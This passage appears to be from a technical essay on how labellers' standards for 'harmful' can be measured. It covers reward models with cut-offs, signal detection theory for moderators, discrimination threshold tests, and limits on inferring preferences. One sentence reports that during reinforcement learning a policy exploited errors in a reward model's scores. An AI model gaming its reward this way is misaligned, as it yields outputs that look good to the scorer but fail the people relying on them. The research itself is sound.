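*Testing the specification of parametric models by using anchoring vignettes* compares rankings based directly on people's answers with rankings from a statistical model, and rejects the standard model in all six areas of health it examines. Incorrect formulas in the model could explain this result even if the vignettes are sound. Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, point out that many vignettes have never been formally tested against the two assumptions.

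Other kinds of anchor have similar problems. Researchers sometimes ask experts which survey questions work the same way in every group, but King and colleagues object that this does not explain how the experts know. Another approach checks each question in turn against the average of the others. This is inconsistent because it treats a question as suspect when checking it but trusts it when checking the others.

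### Comparisons between items

Labellers can also say which of two comments is more harmful. If a labeller forms independent, normally distributed impressions of the two, then

P(comment 1 is more harmful) = Φ((x₁ − x₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)).

The standard t cancels out because it would be subtracted from both degrees, so comparisons reveal differences in degree even when the labellers' standards differ. Reward models usually use a similar formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces Φ with the logistic curve and fixes the amount of noise in advance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* notes that this determines the scores except for an added constant.

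That constant matters for moderation because a developer could know the distances between a thousand comments and still not know whether any of them is unacceptable. Verdicts on the same comments give the cut-off, t, since it lies at the degree where labellers split evenly.

A developer who combines the two kinds of data has to account for their different spreads. In a comparison, s includes only noise that affects each item separately, because a labeller's strict mood affects both comments equally and cancels out. On the forum, the mocking comment is more harmful than the crude joke by half the spread measured from verdicts. If all the variance in verdicts came from separate impressions of each item, 64% of labellers would choose the mocking comment as the more harmful. If half came from varying standards, 69% would, and if all of it did, everyone would. Comparisons can therefore help to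 distinguish varying standards from misperception, which repeated verdicts on one item can't do.

Labellers can also compare remarks across contexts. Suppose they judge a certain sneer and the mocking comment equally harmful on the forum. The developer then asks which does more harm, the sneer on the forum or the mocking comment on the children's site. If the comment hurts children no more than adults, the answers should split evenly. If it does one spread more harm to children, about 76% of labellers should choose it, assuming all the noise comes from separate impressions. This comparison measures the extra harm without using either site's standard. But labellers may find it hard to ignore the standards, and some may choose the comment only because it breaks the children's site's rules.

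*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* turns noise-free verdicts with an unknown threshold into comparisons. In a simple version, a sample is good if it lies within some unknown distance of an unknown centre. If a sample at 3 is good and one at 6 is bad, the centre is closer to 3, so it lies below 4.5. If a sample at 1 is also bad, the centre lies above 2. Neither conclusion requires knowing the distance. Once the centre is known, the unknown distance must lie between the centre's distances to the farthest good sample and the nearest bad one.

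The paper proves that, for normally distributed samples, the error from pairing every good sample with every bad one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, while the error of an ordinary average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the error about tenfold instead of about threefold. Still, in experiments with up to 10,000 samples, methods that used a known threshold consistently had smaller errors than those that relied on pairs.

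Turning verdicts into comparisons can also discard all the useful information. The paper's example is the exponential distribution, which often describes waiting times. A wait of length x gets the score log θ − θx, where θ is the unknown rate. A shorter wait scores higher whatever θ is, so comparisons provide no information about θ. If the threshold is known, verdicts show the longest acceptable wait, which generally leaves two possible values of θ. The waiting times themselves show which is right. Conversely, if a standard is so strict that every sample fails, the verdicts are uninformative, but direct comparisons between the samples can still locate the centre of a normal distribution.

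The fast rate requires noiseless labels, because a single mistaken label can rule out the true centre. With the noisy labels the paper considers, the error again shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Human labellers often disagree about borderline comments, so a developer can't expect the faster rate from their labels.

### Two known cut-offs

A developer who knows two cut-offs can find both an item's degree and its spread. Call the cut-offs t₁ and t₂, with t₂ the higher, and let z₁ and z₂ be the margins for the shares of labellers who put the item above each one. Then

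z₁ = (x − t₁)/s and z₂ = (x − t₂)/s.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes x and leaves z₁ − z₂ = (t₂ − t₁)/s. Therefore

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and x = t₁ + s·z₁.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two cut-offs are enough to fix the scale. Because the cut-offs differ and s is positive, z₁ and z₂ can't be equal, so the solution is unique. Comparisons alone can't give a unique solution because they fix neither the zero nor the unit.

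Two cut-offs would have stopped the developer who assumed equal spreads from ranking the blunt insult above the coded slur. Put the forum's standard at 0 and add a stricter test at 1, such as whether the remark is harmful enough to ban its author:

| Remark | Share above 0 | Share above 1 | z₁ | z₂ | Spread s | Degree x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt insult | 84% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coded slur | 69% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |

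The slur now comes out as the more harmful of the two.

The developer doesn't need to know how much harm either cut-off represents. Within one context, she can call them 0 and 1, because this only sets the scale's zero and unit. But to compare the forum with the children's site, she must know that each cut-off represents the same amount of harm on both sites, and the theorem doesn't help her establish that.

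The estimates can be very imprecise. If a different group of 100 labellers judges the slur against each cut-off, the difference between its margins is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.18. Within one standard error, the spread could be anywhere from about 2 to 15. Reducing the error in the spread to about 10% would take more than 5,000 labellers per cut-off. The paper explains that precision also depends on the choice of cut-offs. If they are too close together, the answers are nearly redundant, and if they are too extreme, almost everyone gives the same answer.

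To apply the theorem, the researchers trained reward models that output a mean score and a spread for each response. One part of the loss measures how well the model predicts people's comparisons, and the other how well it predicts whether a response falls below both cut-offs, between them or above both. In a simulation with known true values, the model recovered the mean and the spread. It did better than a model without cut-offs even when the researchers corrupted 40% of the cut-off labels.

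Preference datasets mostly lack labels of this kind, so the researchers created them using Skywork, an existing reward model, or one of two DeepSeek language models, Pro and Flash, acting as a judge. They then tested the trained models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model gives the better of two responses a higher score. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

| Training data and model size | Bradley–Terry | Mean and spread, no cut-offs | Cut-offs from Skywork | Cut-offs from DeepSeek Flash |
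|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion | 44.7 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 58.6 |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| HelpSteer2, 1 billion | 72.2 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 72.7 |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 87.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| HelpSteer3, 1 billion | 69.1 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| PersonalLLM, 1 billion | 71.3 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 70.3 |

The cut-offs helped a lot with MultiPref, but with HelpSteer2 at the larger size, the model without them did slightly better than either version with them in the table. Gains were also small on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where the 8-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref reached 60.4% accuracy with Bradley–Terry, 60.9% without cut-offs and between 60.5% and 61.3% with them.

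It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from identifying the scale. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so its labels also teach the new model which responses are good, and none of the baselines received those labels. But copying a better judge can't explain all of the improvement, because the larger MultiPref model trained with DeepSeek Flash's labels reached 83.1%, while DeepSeek Flash alone scores 81.7%.

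The researchers also used the trained models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts. The models with cut-offs chose better responses than the baselines, as measured by a separate reward model that stood in for true quality. Results improved further when responses were ranked by a low quantile of the score, x + Φ⁻¹(q)·s with q below one half, which penalises uncertainty. For example, a response with x = 2 and s = 4 has a higher mean than one with x = 1 and s = 1, but at q = 0.25 their scores are about −0.7 and 0.3, so the second ranks higher. In reinforcement learning, the model with a spread but no cut-offs soon deteriorated as training exploited errors in its scores, while the versions with cut-offs remained stable.

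The theorem also assumes that the share of a response's labels above each cut-off is strictly between 0% and 100%. The experiments don't meet this assumption, because each response has one fixed score from Skywork or DeepSeek, so the share is always 0% or 100%. The model can estimate a spread only by learning from similar responses and from people's comparisons. Its s therefore partly measures how much the judge's scores vary among responses that the model treats as similar.

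The cut-offs were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the judge's scores on the training data, so they fix a scale but don't measure a human norm. If every response in the training data were dangerous, a quarter of them would still score above the upper cut-off. Safety also made up only 10% of the DeepSeek score, less than factual correctness or completeness.

A developer who wants the forum's own standard could use two reference comments as cut-offs, with the milder at 0 and the worse at 1. If 84% of labellers say the mocking comment is more harmful than the milder one and 50% say it is more harmful than the worse one, its degree is 1. After placing many comments this way, she can plot the forum's verdicts against their degrees, as with the decibels. The threshold t is the degree at which half the labellers say "harmful". The unit is the difference in harm between the two reference comments,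 so she can compare the children's site's standard with the forum's only if the site's labellers judge the same two comments as they appeared on the forum, with the same victims.

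## Strict standards and mistaken facts

Reference comments fix the scale only if labellers notice what is in them. Suppose someone posts a slur in code, with digits in place of some letters, and a labeller calls it acceptable. She may have recognised the slur and thought the forum allows it, or she may have taken it for a typing error. She needs clearer rules if she was too lenient, and an explanation of the code if she missed the slur. In both cases, a reward model trained on her label learns that the slur is acceptable.

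### Signal detection theory

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a person's ability to notice something from her readiness to report it. The method requires items whose true category the researcher already knows. The hit rate, H, is the share of truly harmful items that a labeller calls harmful. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of harmless items that she calls harmful. Let z be the inverse normal curve, which turns a share into a margin. Her sensitivity, d' (pronounced "dee-prime"), and her criterion, c, are

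d' = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −(z(H) + z(FA))/2.

If harmful items have degree x₁ and harmless ones x₀, then z(H) = (x₁ − t)/s and z(FA) = (x₀ − t)/s, so

d' = (x₁ − x₀)/s and c = (t − (x₀ + x₁)/2)/s.

The measure d' is how far apart the two kinds of item look to the labeller, in units of the spread, and her standard t cancels out of it. The criterion c measures how far her standard lies above the midpoint between the two kinds, so a positive c means she is lenient.

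| Labeller | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 16% | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Ben | 69% | 7% | 0.50 | −1.48 | 1.97 | 0.49 |

Ben is just as good as Ana at telling harmful comments from harmless ones, but he misses about twice as many harmful comments because he needs to see more harm before he objects. With 100 comments of each kind, the standard error would be about 0.21 for Ana's d' and about 0.11 for her c.

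This can't be seen from the overall rate of "harmful" verdicts. If half the comments are harmful, Ana says "harmful" 50% of the time and Ben 38%. Chloe also says it 38% of the time, but she catches only 56% of the harmful comments and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. Her d' is about 1 and her c about 0.35, so she notices much less than Ben and is slightly stricter. Many other pairs of d' and c would also produce 38%.

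Even with known categories, c can change when the standard doesn't. Put harmless comments at 0, harmful ones at 2 and Ana's standard at 1, with s = 1. Suppose users invent new codes that make the harmful comments look to her as if they were at 1. Her hit rate falls to 50% and her false-alarm rate stays at 16%, so d' = 1 and c = 0.5. Her criterion is now almost the same as Ben's because the midpoint between harmless and harmful comments has moved, not because she has become more lenient. The distance from the harmless comments up to her standard, −z(FA), is still 1, whereas Ben's is 1.5. That distance is the better guide to t when labellers differ only in how much harm they miss.

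A radar operator's screen shows an aircraft or it doesn't, but a vague norm supplies no such categories. Suppose that a site has equal numbers of mild, borderline and severe comments, and that Ana calls 2%, 50% and 98% of them harmful. If an expert counts the borderline comments as harmful, her hit rate is 74% and her false-alarm rate 2%, so c is +0.7 and she looks lenient. If the expert counts them as harmless, the rates are 98% and 26%, and with c = −0.7 she looks strict. Her d' is 2.7 either way. The criterion therefore measures her standard relative to the expert's. (The crossing-point method avoids this, but it needs a measured degree for every item.)

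### Implied thresholds at Facebook

In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) at Facebook proposed applying signal detection theory to the company's content labellers. They illustrate the method with a hypothetical policy against bullying and report no estimates for real labellers. The method treats a policy expert's judgments of a sample of posts as the truth. The team then computes a labeller's two error rates separately for posts by different groups of users, and uses them to calculate her threshold and d' for each group. They measure the threshold from the average harmless post, so in the notation above it is −z(FA).

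That threshold is in units of the labeller's own impressions, so the researchers convert it into a probability. The implied threshold is the chance that a post exactly at her cut-off really violates the policy. If v is the share of all posts that do, Bayes' rule gives

implied threshold = 1/(1 + ((1 − v)/v)·e^(−d'c)).

A labeler's implied threshold shows how they weigh missed violations against wrongful removals. Someone who removes posts that have at least a 20% chance of being violations acts as if missing a violation were four times as bad as removing an innocent post. If half the posts are violations, Ana's implied threshold is 50% and Ben's is 72%. Ana therefore treats the two errors as equally bad, while Ben acts as if a missed violation were only 0.38 times as bad as a wrongful removal.

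Equal error rates don't imply equal treatment on this account. Suppose Ana catches 84% of violations and wrongly flags 16% of innocent posts in each of two groups, but half of the first group's posts are violations and only a tenth of the second group's are. Her implied thresholds are then 50% for the first group and 10% for the second, so she removes the second group's posts on much weaker evidence. Bakalar and colleagues argue that if errors are equally harmful whichever group they affect, labellers should apply the same implied threshold to both.

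They also object that error rates depend on easy cases. A group that posts "Happy birthday!" more often will have a lower false-alarm rate, because nobody would remove those posts. Signal detection theory reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If Ana's mix also included one obviously innocent post for every innocent post that is hard to judge, her false-alarm rate would halve to 8%. Her estimated implied threshold would fall only from 50% to 45%, even though she judged the difficult posts exactly as before.

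The error arises because the method assumes that impressions of innocent posts and impressions of violations follow two normal curves with equal spreads. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of obvious violations, obviously innocent posts and ambiguous ones would break this assumption and bias the estimates. They add that a low d' is hard to interpret, since it could mean that the posts are difficult for anyone or that the labeller rushes because she cares little about errors affecting one group. They suggest that models that include decision time might help.

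The method has a more basic limit for our purposes. It can show that labellers depart from the policy, but not whether the policy sets the right threshold, because its "truth" is an expert's decision about whether a post violates the policy as written. Bakalar and colleagues treat where the threshold should be as a separate question for the people who write the policy.

### Later outcomes

Researchers don't need an expert for police searches, because a search shows whether the driver was carrying contraband. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, assume that an officer searches a car when the probability of contraband, x, exceeds a threshold, t. If officers use a lower t for black drivers than for white drivers, they are discriminating against black drivers.

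The economist Gary Becker proposed a simpler outcome test, which compares how often searches succeed. A lower success rate for one group suggests that officers search that group on weaker evidence, but the rates can differ even when the threshold is the same. Suppose that white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, that black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and that officers search everyone above 10%. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50%. This problem is called infra-marginality, because the average person searched may be far from the margin, where the threshold applies. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes the same error in lending, where the test can wrongly indicate that a bank held one group to a stricter standard.

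Search rates and success rates together don't establish which group faces discrimination either. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. In the first, the threshold is 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, so officers discriminate against red drivers. In the second, the threshold is 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, whose risks are more spread out, so officers discriminate against blue drivers.

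Their threshold test therefore adds an assumption, because each combination of race and police department has three unknowns (the average risk, how much risk varies between drivers, and the threshold) but only two observed rates. With four races and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates. The researchers assume that a driver's race shifts the distribution of risk in the same way in every department, on a suitable scale. This reduces the unknowns to 606, including a separate threshold for each race in each department.

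They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina:

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Searches of black drivers succeeded almost as often as searches of white drivers, yet the estimated threshold for searching black drivers was less than half as high. In Raleigh, searches of black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% vs. 13%), but the estimated threshold for black drivers was still lower (6% vs. 9%).

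These thresholds refer to the true probability of contraband, which may differ from what the officer believed. Suppose an officer means to search everyone above 15% but overestimates the risk from black drivers, so that a true 7% looks like 15%. The test would give a threshold of 7% for black drivers, the same as if he had knowingly applied a lower one. Simoiu and colleagues note that random errors in perceiving risk act like variation in the threshold, and show in simulations that moderate variation leaves the gaps between groups in place. A systematic error, however, shifts the threshold itself. We can therefore use the outcomes to separate drivers' actual risk from the threshold officers effectively apply, but not to determine whether a lower threshold comes from a double standard or a mistaken belief.

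Later versions keep this structure and change the assumptions. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) reduced the computing time from hours to minutes by modelling the officer's evidence as two normal curves, one for people with weapons and one for people without. The curves must have equal spreads. Otherwise an unusually low signal could indicate a weapon, and a cut-off on the signal would not be a cut-off on the probability of a weapon.

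Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, compare police stops in daylight and after dark, when officers find it harder to see a person's race. They assume that each group's risk is the same just before and just after nightfall, and that thresholds can only fall in the dark. In simulations, their test detected more of the true cases of bias than the standard test but estimated the thresholds less accurately. They attribute the standard test's smaller errors to overfitting. That explanation is odd because the true thresholds are known in a simulation, and the standard test's estimates were closer to them.

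The assumption that risk stays fixed across contexts is plausible for twilight, because nightfall doesn't cause anyone to carry contraband. It is much less plausible for the forum and the children's site, where a different audience may change the harm.

A label of "harmful" can seldom be checked against an outcome the way a police search can be checked by whether it found contraband. Exceptions include money lost to a scam and violence that follows a threat. For mockery, a platform could ask the targets how upset they were, but distress comes in degrees, so somebody would have to decide how much of it counts, and that decision is another standard. Police lack outcomes for the drivers they don't search, whereas a platform would lack full outcomes for the comments it removes. A comment does its full harm only if it stays up, so the platform would learn least about the comments that its moderators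 considered worst.

### Random assignment

Doctors' mistakes can come to light when a patient they sent home turns out to be ill. The economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu used such cases to study radiologists who look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their method relies on hospitals assigning patients to radiologists more or less at random, so that every radiologist sees about the same share of ill patients. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. Chan and colleagues found that they missed more. Differences in thresholds alone can't produce that pattern, so the radiologists must also differ in skill.

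Skill and thresholds can also be connected. Take two moderators who both think that missing a harmful comment is twice as bad as flagging a harmless one, and suppose that half the comments are harmful. By the formula for the implied threshold, each of them does best with c = −ln(2)/d':

| Moderator | d' | Best c | H | FA | Says "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptive | 2 | −0.35 | 91% | 26% | 58% |
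| Less perceptive | 1 | −0.69 | 88% | 58% | 73% |

The less perceptive moderator flags more comments and still misses more of the harmful ones. She weighs the two errors exactly as her colleague does, and her criterion looks stricter only because she is less sure of what she sees. She needs training. If a developer told her to be more lenient instead, she would miss even more harmful comments.

Let v be the share of a radiologist's patients who are ill, D the share she diagnoses as ill, and M the share who are ill but whom she sends home. Her hit rate is then H = 1 − M/v, and her false-alarm rate is FA = (D − v + M)/(1 − v). Random assignment of patients makes v the same for every radiologist, but researchers still need an estimate of v. Without one, they can only narrow H and FA to a range. They also need missed cases to be discovered equally often for every radiologist.

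*Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) builds skill into a similar model of doctors who treat urinary tract infections. Each doctor forms an impression centred on the patient's true condition, and a more skilled doctor's impressions have less noise (a smaller s). A doctor may gain skill by reading the patient's history closely or interpreting a urine test correctly. Labellers could also differ in whether they read the whole thread or know the slang.

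A platform can randomise more easily than a hospital, since it only has to shuffle the queue, but it lacks M. Without outcomes, random assignment would show that two moderators differ in how often they say "harmful", but not whether the one who says it less often is lenient or inattentive. The platform could ask experts to recheck comments that moderators had left up, but then M would depend on the experts' own threshold for "harmful".

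### Choices that only a mistake can explain

Ashesh Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022) offers a way to distinguish an unusual standard from a wrong belief, which the threshold tests do not. Its main case is judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. A judge who detains many people may dislike risk or may misjudge it. Rambachan assumes that certain facts about a defendant may affect the judge's prediction but not how much the judge minds wrongly detaining or wrongly releasing someone. If defendants differ only in those facts, and the judge detains low-risk ones while releasing high-risk ones, no weighting of these errors can justify the decisions, so the judge must be predicting badly.

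The coded slur shows how this would work for harm. A moderator may reasonably apply different standards to different sites, but spelling alone should not change how much harm she tolerates. Suppose a slur hurts its targets equally whether it is written in plain letters or in digits, but she removes only the plain version. Leniency can't explain the difference, because a standard lenient enough to allow one version would allow both, so she probably failed to recognise the code.

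The argument depends on a measure of how hurt the targets were. Random assignment can supply part of the missing data, because lenient moderators leave up comments very similar to those a strict moderator removes. The argument also depends on agreement that spelling is irrelevant to the standard. If the forum's rules allow obscured profanity, the moderator may have been following them. The verdicts can't show which features ought to be irrelevant, so someone has to decide that in advance.

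### Preferences and imperfect behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that such decisions are unavoidable in general. It considers an AI system that knows what a person would do in every situation and tries to work out what she wants. The paper splits her behaviour into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and contains all her skill, biases and errors. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one can choose a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward.

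A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and they argue that this favours absurd explanations. Applied to a moderator who leaves coded slurs up and removes plain ones, three of the shortest are:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner is just a list of what she does.
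- She wants to do exactly what she does in each case, and does it perfectly.
- She wants to do the opposite in each case, and gets every decision wrong.

The sensible account, in which she dislikes slurs but doesn't know the code, takes longer to write down because it must specify which codes she knows and how often she slips. Favouring simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible account from one that reverses both the wants and the planner, because reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

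This ambiguity can change which action looks best, unlike the arbitrary choice of a scale's zero and unit. For example, reversing the rewards makes the worst action look best. Observing the person in more environments may not help, because every explanation already fits everything she would do.

Part of the argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible account could be the shortest. The paper conjectures that the sensible account is complex, citing the number and variety of known human biases and the failure of past attempts to find a simple theory of them. The result also allows implausible planners. The threshold account excludes most of them by assuming that people are more likely to say "harmful" as harm increases. This assumption rules out a moderator whose judgments are all reversed, but it doesn't determine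 whether the moderator is lenient or has missed something.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These beliefs can't be learned from observation alone. People often agree about when someone else has made a mistake, so they must already share many of these assumptions. A developer could write some down, for example that an adult who reads an explicit death threat will understand it.

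### Attention and defaults

*Attention Limited Reward Learning*, published in July 2026, reaches a similar limit without such extreme planners. It concerns "passive" comparisons, in which the developer collects people's choices but neither records nor controls how closely they look. In its model,

log-odds of choosing option 1 = η + β(r₁ − r₂).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards the person would assign after careful thought, β is her attention, and η is her default, such as a habit of choosing the first or the more fluent answer. A verdict on a single item has the same form, with margin x/s − t/s, so 1/s corresponds to the attention β and −t/s corresponds to the default η.

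If 62% of people choose option 1, the log-odds are 0.5. At least three accounts fit:

| Gap in reward | Attention β | Default η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Assuming that nobody has a default would rule out the explanation that option 1 is actually worse. But we still couldn't tell whether the gap is 0.5 or 5, because the choices depend only on the product of attention and gap. This matters a great deal for safety, because a subtly dangerous answer would produce a large gap that few people notice.

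Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In the paper's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because B's advantage over C is easy to see. The majority prefers the better answer in each pair, but a standard Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

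The paper looked for signs of such inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that giving each model a single score could not reproduce it, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it could also arise from pooling votes from people with different preferences and on prompts that call for different qualities.

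Low attention increases the number of labels needed, even when the developer knows the exact level of attention and nobody has a default. If the gap is 1 and attention is 1, any method needs at least four labels to identify the better of two options with at most a 5% chance of error. If attention is 0.1, that minimum rises to 325, and a simple majority vote would need about 1,080.

As a remedy, the paper proposes measuring how people evaluate the options and getting them to look harder at the comparisons that matter. In its reanalysis of choices between tilted bars, a single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the gap, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. Telling four gap sizes apart can take up to two bits, so response times could help only across many labels. The paper also advises developers to be suspicious of near-even splits on safety questions, because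 they may show that people missed the difference.

A developer could test more directly whether labellers missed the coded slur by explaining the code to a random half of them and comparing the two halves. If 31% of the uninformed half and 69% of the informed half answer "harmful", many of the uninformed labellers probably missed the slur. If the share is 31% in both halves, most labellers either knew the code already or tolerate what it means. The explanation would have to be neutral, because labellers may take it as a hint that the developer wants a stricter standard.

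## How the question and the mix of cases move the standard

Labellers' standards also depend on how a developer words the question and on which other cases they have just judged. A developer might try to avoid this by asking only for facts, such as whether a comment contains obscene language, and then applying the forum's rule herself. The labellers' ideas about what deserves removal would then seem to play no part.

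### Asking for the facts and applying the rule

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this shortcut in four settings. They invented a rule for each, which an item breaks if it has any of three features:

| Setting | Features that break the rule |
|---|---|
| Clothing (office or school dress code) | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
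| Meal (school food policy) | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pet (dogs in an apartment building) | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking |
| Comment (discussion forum) | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar; threats; obscene language |

Each setting had 2,000 photos or comments. In the descriptive condition, 20 people per item said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever a person answered yes to at least one feature. In the normative condition, another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Nobody labelled the same setting in both conditions. Logically, the two procedures should give the same result.

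In all four settings, the factual answers implied more violations than people reported directly. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for Clothing and Comment, and 15 to 20 points for Meal and Pet. If we ignore the direction of each item's gap, the average is about 10 points for Clothing and Comment and 20 for Meal and Pet. These absolute gaps partly reflect small samples. Two groups of 20 people from the same population would differ by an average of about 13 points on an item that splits the population evenly, and about 8 points on an item that 90% answer the same way. The signed differences, given first, are better evidence because sampling errors in opposite directions cancel out over 2,000 items.

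The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for Comment to 37.8% for Meal. Among contentious meals, where at least 20% of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest, it was 63%. A test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of items by chance, so the 3.5% is no evidence that the labels for any particular comment changed. Moderate changes are still possible, because with 20 people in each condition, the test would detect a true fall from 50% to 31% only about one time in five.

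The "any of three" rule may explain part of the gap. If a labeller has a 20% chance of saying yes to each of three doubtful features, and her answers are independent, she will report at least one feature 49% of the time. Someone who judges the item as a whole may not let three small doubts add up like this. However, the gap also appeared for single features, with people reporting 11 of the 12 more often in the descriptive condition than in the normative one.

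People in the normative condition also knew what the judgement was for, and "high skin exposure" may mean something different at an office than at a party. The researchers therefore added a third condition, in which people answered the factual questions after learning, for example, that the clothes should suit an office or school. In every setting, the number of violations implied by their answers still differed significantly from the number in the direct verdicts. For Meal and Pet, the extra context made no significant difference to the factual answers. The results also did not differ significantly between people who gave their verdict before listing the features and those who gave it after, or between questions about violating the rule and questions about complying with it.

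Balagopalan and colleagues then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on direct verdicts about new items. The classifiers trained on factual answers were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The loss of accuracy was comparable to that from adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, training a small language model on direct verdicts instead of factual answers improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model still trained on factual answers improved it by 2.1%.

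Comparing the errors in factual labels to label noise understates the problem in one respect. Random errors tend to average out as a dataset grows, but these errors are mostly in the same direction, so a better classifier would reproduce them more accurately.

### A higher standard or a different kind of judgement

People in the normative condition tended to give items the benefit of the doubt. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that participants may have considered wrongly reporting a violation worse than getting a fact wrong, because it could harm another person.

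On the threshold account, a labeller who dislikes false accusations more will have a higher threshold t. Suppose half the items break a rule and a labeller minds a false accusation twice as much as a missed violation. Her best cut-off then rises by ln(2)/d' spreads, where d' is her sensitivity, by the same reasoning as for the two moderators' best criteria. With d' = 2, it rises by 0.35 spreads, and the share of "violation" verdicts on an item at the old cut-off falls from 50% to 36%. With d' = 1, it rises by 0.69 spreads and the share falls to 24%. A fairly mild dislike of false accusations could produce gaps of 15 to 25 points on borderline items.

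If this explanation is right, a developer with many factual labels could collect direct verdicts on a few hundred of the same items, estimate how much higher the standard is for direct verdicts, and subtract that amount from every margin.

The paper concludes, more pessimistically, that normative judgement is "a holistic process that cannot be neatly decomposed" into finding facts and applying rules. Suppose equally many people call two comments obscene. One celebrates "a damn good goal", and the other swears at someone whose father has just died. Labellers asked to enforce a rule against obscene language might excuse the first and remove the second, because they think about what the rule is for. Since the two comments have the same factual margin, no single correction to the margins could reproduce both verdicts.

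The published results don't show which account is right. If only t differs, items with the same share of factual violations should also have the same share of direct ones, apart from sampling error. These direct shares varied a good deal, but with 20 labels per item, sampling error alone typically puts a share near 50% off by 11 points. The twelfth feature, which people didn't report more often in the descriptive condition, is slight evidence against a uniform shift, unless it had few borderline cases. The benefit of the doubt is the simpler explanation and fits the direction of the average gap in every setting, but it still needs a test with far more labels per item.

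Even if the shortcut is correct, it doesn't get rid of standards, because the factual questions contain their own. "Large", "high sugar" and "obscene" are all vague. A developer who asks about three features has replaced one t with three, and she must still decide how to combine the answers.

### Whose standard a question asks for

"Descriptive" has a second meaning in research on labelling. As Balagopalan and colleagues explain, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) use it for labelling meant to record the variety of labellers' own beliefs, for instance about what is hateful. In "prescriptive" labelling, labellers get detailed guidelines for applying a single belief, such as the platform's definition of hate speech. Descriptive labelling in this sense lets each labeller keep her own t, while prescriptive labelling tries to give them all the same one, so that any remaining disagreement points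 to careless reading or unclear guidelines.

Balagopalan and colleagues would call both approaches descriptive, since a labeller who applies a detailed definition of hate speech describes what a comment contains without judging whether it violates the policy. Their results suggest that she might be more lenient when asked about violations, even if the policy bans whatever meets the definition.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks why a developer should care what annotators think in the first place. They may extend the developer's own judgement to cases she has no time for, they may provide evidence about something, or they may have some authority to decide. Each role suits different questions and gives the standard a different meaning:

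| Role | Example of a question | What the annotators' standard represents |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | The developer's standard |
| Evidence about a fact | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Nothing in itself, since the developer wants the fact |
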